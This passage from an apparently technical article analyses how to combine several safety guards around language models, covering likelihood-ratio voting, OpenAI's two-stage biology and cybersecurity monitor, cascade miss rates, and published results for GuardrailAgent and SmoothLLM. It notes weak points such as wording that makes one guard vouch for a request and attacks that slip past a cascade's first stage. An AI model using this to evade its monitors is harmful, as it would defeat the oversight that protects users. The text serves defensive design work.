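| Three | 729,000 | 98.6% | 99.99% |

If one of three guards flags a request and the other two pass it, the request is slightly less likely to be an attack than it was before any guard checked it, yet a veto rule still blocks it. Two flags are strong evidence of an attack, but when attacks are rare, most requests with two flags are still harmless.

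The last column is a reason to use different thresholds for different users. OpenAI does something similar, applying stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and looser ones to organisations it has vetted.

Refusing the requests with the highest combined ratios misses the fewest attacks for a given false refusal rate. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. With three equally good, independent guards, this amounts to counting flags. With unequal guards, it can differ sharply from a majority vote. For example, a set of narrow patterns might miss half of all attacks but flag only 0.01% of harmless requests. A flag from it has a ratio of 5,000, so if two of the other guards pass the request, the combined ratio is still about 51, but a majority vote of the three would let the request through.

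The same method works with scores, which contain information that a verdict leaves out. If three guards each score a request just below their thresholds, all three pass it, even though the scores together may justify refusing it. In the bell-curve example, the best rule adds the scores and refuses if the total is too high. At a false refusal rate of 1%, it lets through 0.004% of attacks, compared with 0.12% for the majority vote. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 among attacks and among harmless requests, adding them lets through 1.8% of attacks, still far less than the 10% that one guard lets through.

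Keeping the scores is most useful when guards are often uncertain and their scores reflect that. It adds nothing for pattern-matching rules, which either match or don't. The developer also needs enough examples to estimate the ratios or weights, and has to account for overlap between the guards. If the three guards are identical copies, three flags multiply the odds of an attack by 90 rather than 729,000. When 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, a request flagged by all three copies has a 0.9% chance of being harmful, but assuming independence would give 98.6%.

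Developers can account for overlap between guards by testing them together to choose the weights, as Anthropic did for its probe and text classifier. The weights will still reflect the attacks in the test. An attacker might also look for wording that makes one guard score a request as almost certainly harmless, which can outweigh moderately suspicious scores from the others. Converting scores to verdicts limits this, because a pass in the example always counts as a ratio of at least 0.1. A developer who keeps the scores can get similar protection by capping how far any one guard can lower the total.

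### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra conversations about biology and cybersecurity in two stages. Fast topic classifiers first look for messages about either subject. If any of them flags a message, a slower reasoning model classifies the response by threat type and blocks it if it is high-risk. The system therefore refuses only if both stages flag. Unlike in Anthropic's cascade, the final decision doesn't use the first stage's score.

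OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports recall and precision for an earlier version that covered only biology. Recall is the share of relevant items that a stage flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Stage | What it looks for | Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Anything about biology | Examples that resemble ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
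| Reasoning monitor | Help with weapons or risky research | Hard cases labelled by biologists | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The product of the two recall figures, about 80%, is not the recall of the whole system. The monitor's test was deliberately difficult and included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so the monitor's recall on ordinary misuse may be higher. The classifier's 96% recall is for biology of any kind, and it could be lower for people who disguise their requests.

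Neither figure measures how well the monitor catches what the protected model misses. In the same system card, the model alone responded safely to 87.9% of prompts from biologists who were trying to break it, so the monitor is needed for the other 12.1%. Karne found that other guards often did much worse on requests that the model answered, so the monitor's recall on such requests might be well below 83.8%.

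The savings in computation are easier to estimate. If 5% of messages are about biology, the topic classifier would send about 6.5% of all messages to the monitor, based on its reported figures. If the monitor needs 100 times as much computation as the classifier, the two stages together need about 7.5% of the computation of running the monitor on every message. About a quarter of the classifier's flags in the test were wrong, but those mistakes only waste some computation, because the monitor can still allow the response.

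In a cascade such as Anthropic's, attacks that the first stage misses never reach the second. If the classifier misses 4% of attacks and the monitor catches 83.8% of those the classifier flags, about 20% of all attacks get past the pair.

Checking for a topic is a sensible way to limit such misses, because an attacker has to hide from the monitor that the conversation is about biology at all and still get a usable answer. In the 2025 version, the classifier read the user's messages, the agent's exchanges with external tools and the final output, so disguising only the original question might not be enough.

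For Astra, OpenAI uses an updated version of its older topic classifiers together with others that read the model's activations. If the first stage escalates whatever either of two classifiers flags, and each misses 4% of attacks, together they would miss 0.16% with independent misses, or 1.7% with a correlation (φ) of 0.4 between their misses. False alarms from the extra classifier would mostly add computation, not refusals. This makes the first stage of a cascade a particularly good place for guards that fail differently, although attacks that the second stage misses still get through.

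OpenAI also trains Astra's own biology refusals separately from the classifiers to make their errors less correlated. This is a reasonable precaution, but measuring its effect would require running the same attacks against versions trained separately and versions trained together.

Four outside organisations attacked Astra's safeguards with help that ordinary users don't get, including feedback on blocking decisions at different stages. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them. These tests covered the model and its safeguards together, so they don't show how much the two-stage rule contributed.

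The rule also affects how long people wait. Suppose three guards take 0.05, 0.3 and 2 seconds and run at the same time. Under a veto, a harmless request waits 2 seconds for the slowest guard. Under a majority rule, it can go ahead after 0.3 seconds if the two faster guards pass it. In a cascade that starts with the fastest guard, most harmless requests wait only 0.05 seconds. In higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI's activation classifiers can pause an answer partway through while a separate check determines whether it should continue, so the delay falls mainly on conversations that look suspicious.

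### Two published combinations

GuardrailAgent, the system in which an input guard learns from an output guard, uses a veto. Chang and colleagues measured how many attacks it detected with the input guard alone and with both guards, and did the same for two existing products reading prompts alone or prompts and answers:

| Protected model | GuardrailAgent | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
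| ChatGLM3-6B | 93.1% → 93.9% | 67.6% → 72.0% | 39.5% → 39.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 90.9% → 93.1% | 68.3% → 73.1% | 38.3% → 38.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.0% → 94.0% | 69.4% → 69.1% | 33.2% → 33.2% |

GuardrailAgent's output guard caught roughly 12% to 25% of the attacks that its input guard missed. OpenAI's moderation tool gained almost nothing from a second check by the same product. (The small fall for Llama Guard 4 on GPT-3.5 can't be an effect of the veto, which can only add detections, so it may come from separate runs.)

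The published F1 scores imply that GuardrailAgent flagged roughly 1% to 2% of 1,000 harmless prompts, with or without the output guard. The output guard therefore seems to have caught more attacks while adding few false refusals, at least on these prompts. Llama Guard 4's scores imply that it flagged almost none of them, so the two systems were not equally strict. A more sensitive threshold for Llama Guard 4 might have narrowed the gap of about 22 percentage points between them on ChatGLM3-6B. The attacks also came from existing collections, and nobody adapted them to the guards.

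SmoothLLM, which works like the perturbation layer around Vicuna, instead takes a majority vote among the protected model's responses to altered copies of a prompt. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it lowered the success rate of one attack, which adds nonsense text, from 13% to 2%. But across nine attacks, the average success rate was 30.3% with SmoothLLM, against 23.7% with no protection and 13.5% with the best single guard, the version of GuardReasoner that reads prompts.

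The whole increase came from one set of multi-turn attacks, which succeeded 89.3% of the time with SmoothLLM and 22.7% without it. The other eight sets succeeded an average of 23.0% of the time with SmoothLLM and 23.8% without it, so the vote made little difference there. One would expect this because the voters are copies of one model and will often make the same mistake.

SmoothLLM also had a comparatively high false refusal rate, but it needed no extra graphics memory. Most guards in the comparison added no more than about half a second of delay. GuardReasoner gave the best protection but was among the slowest, and its false refusal rate was also relatively high.
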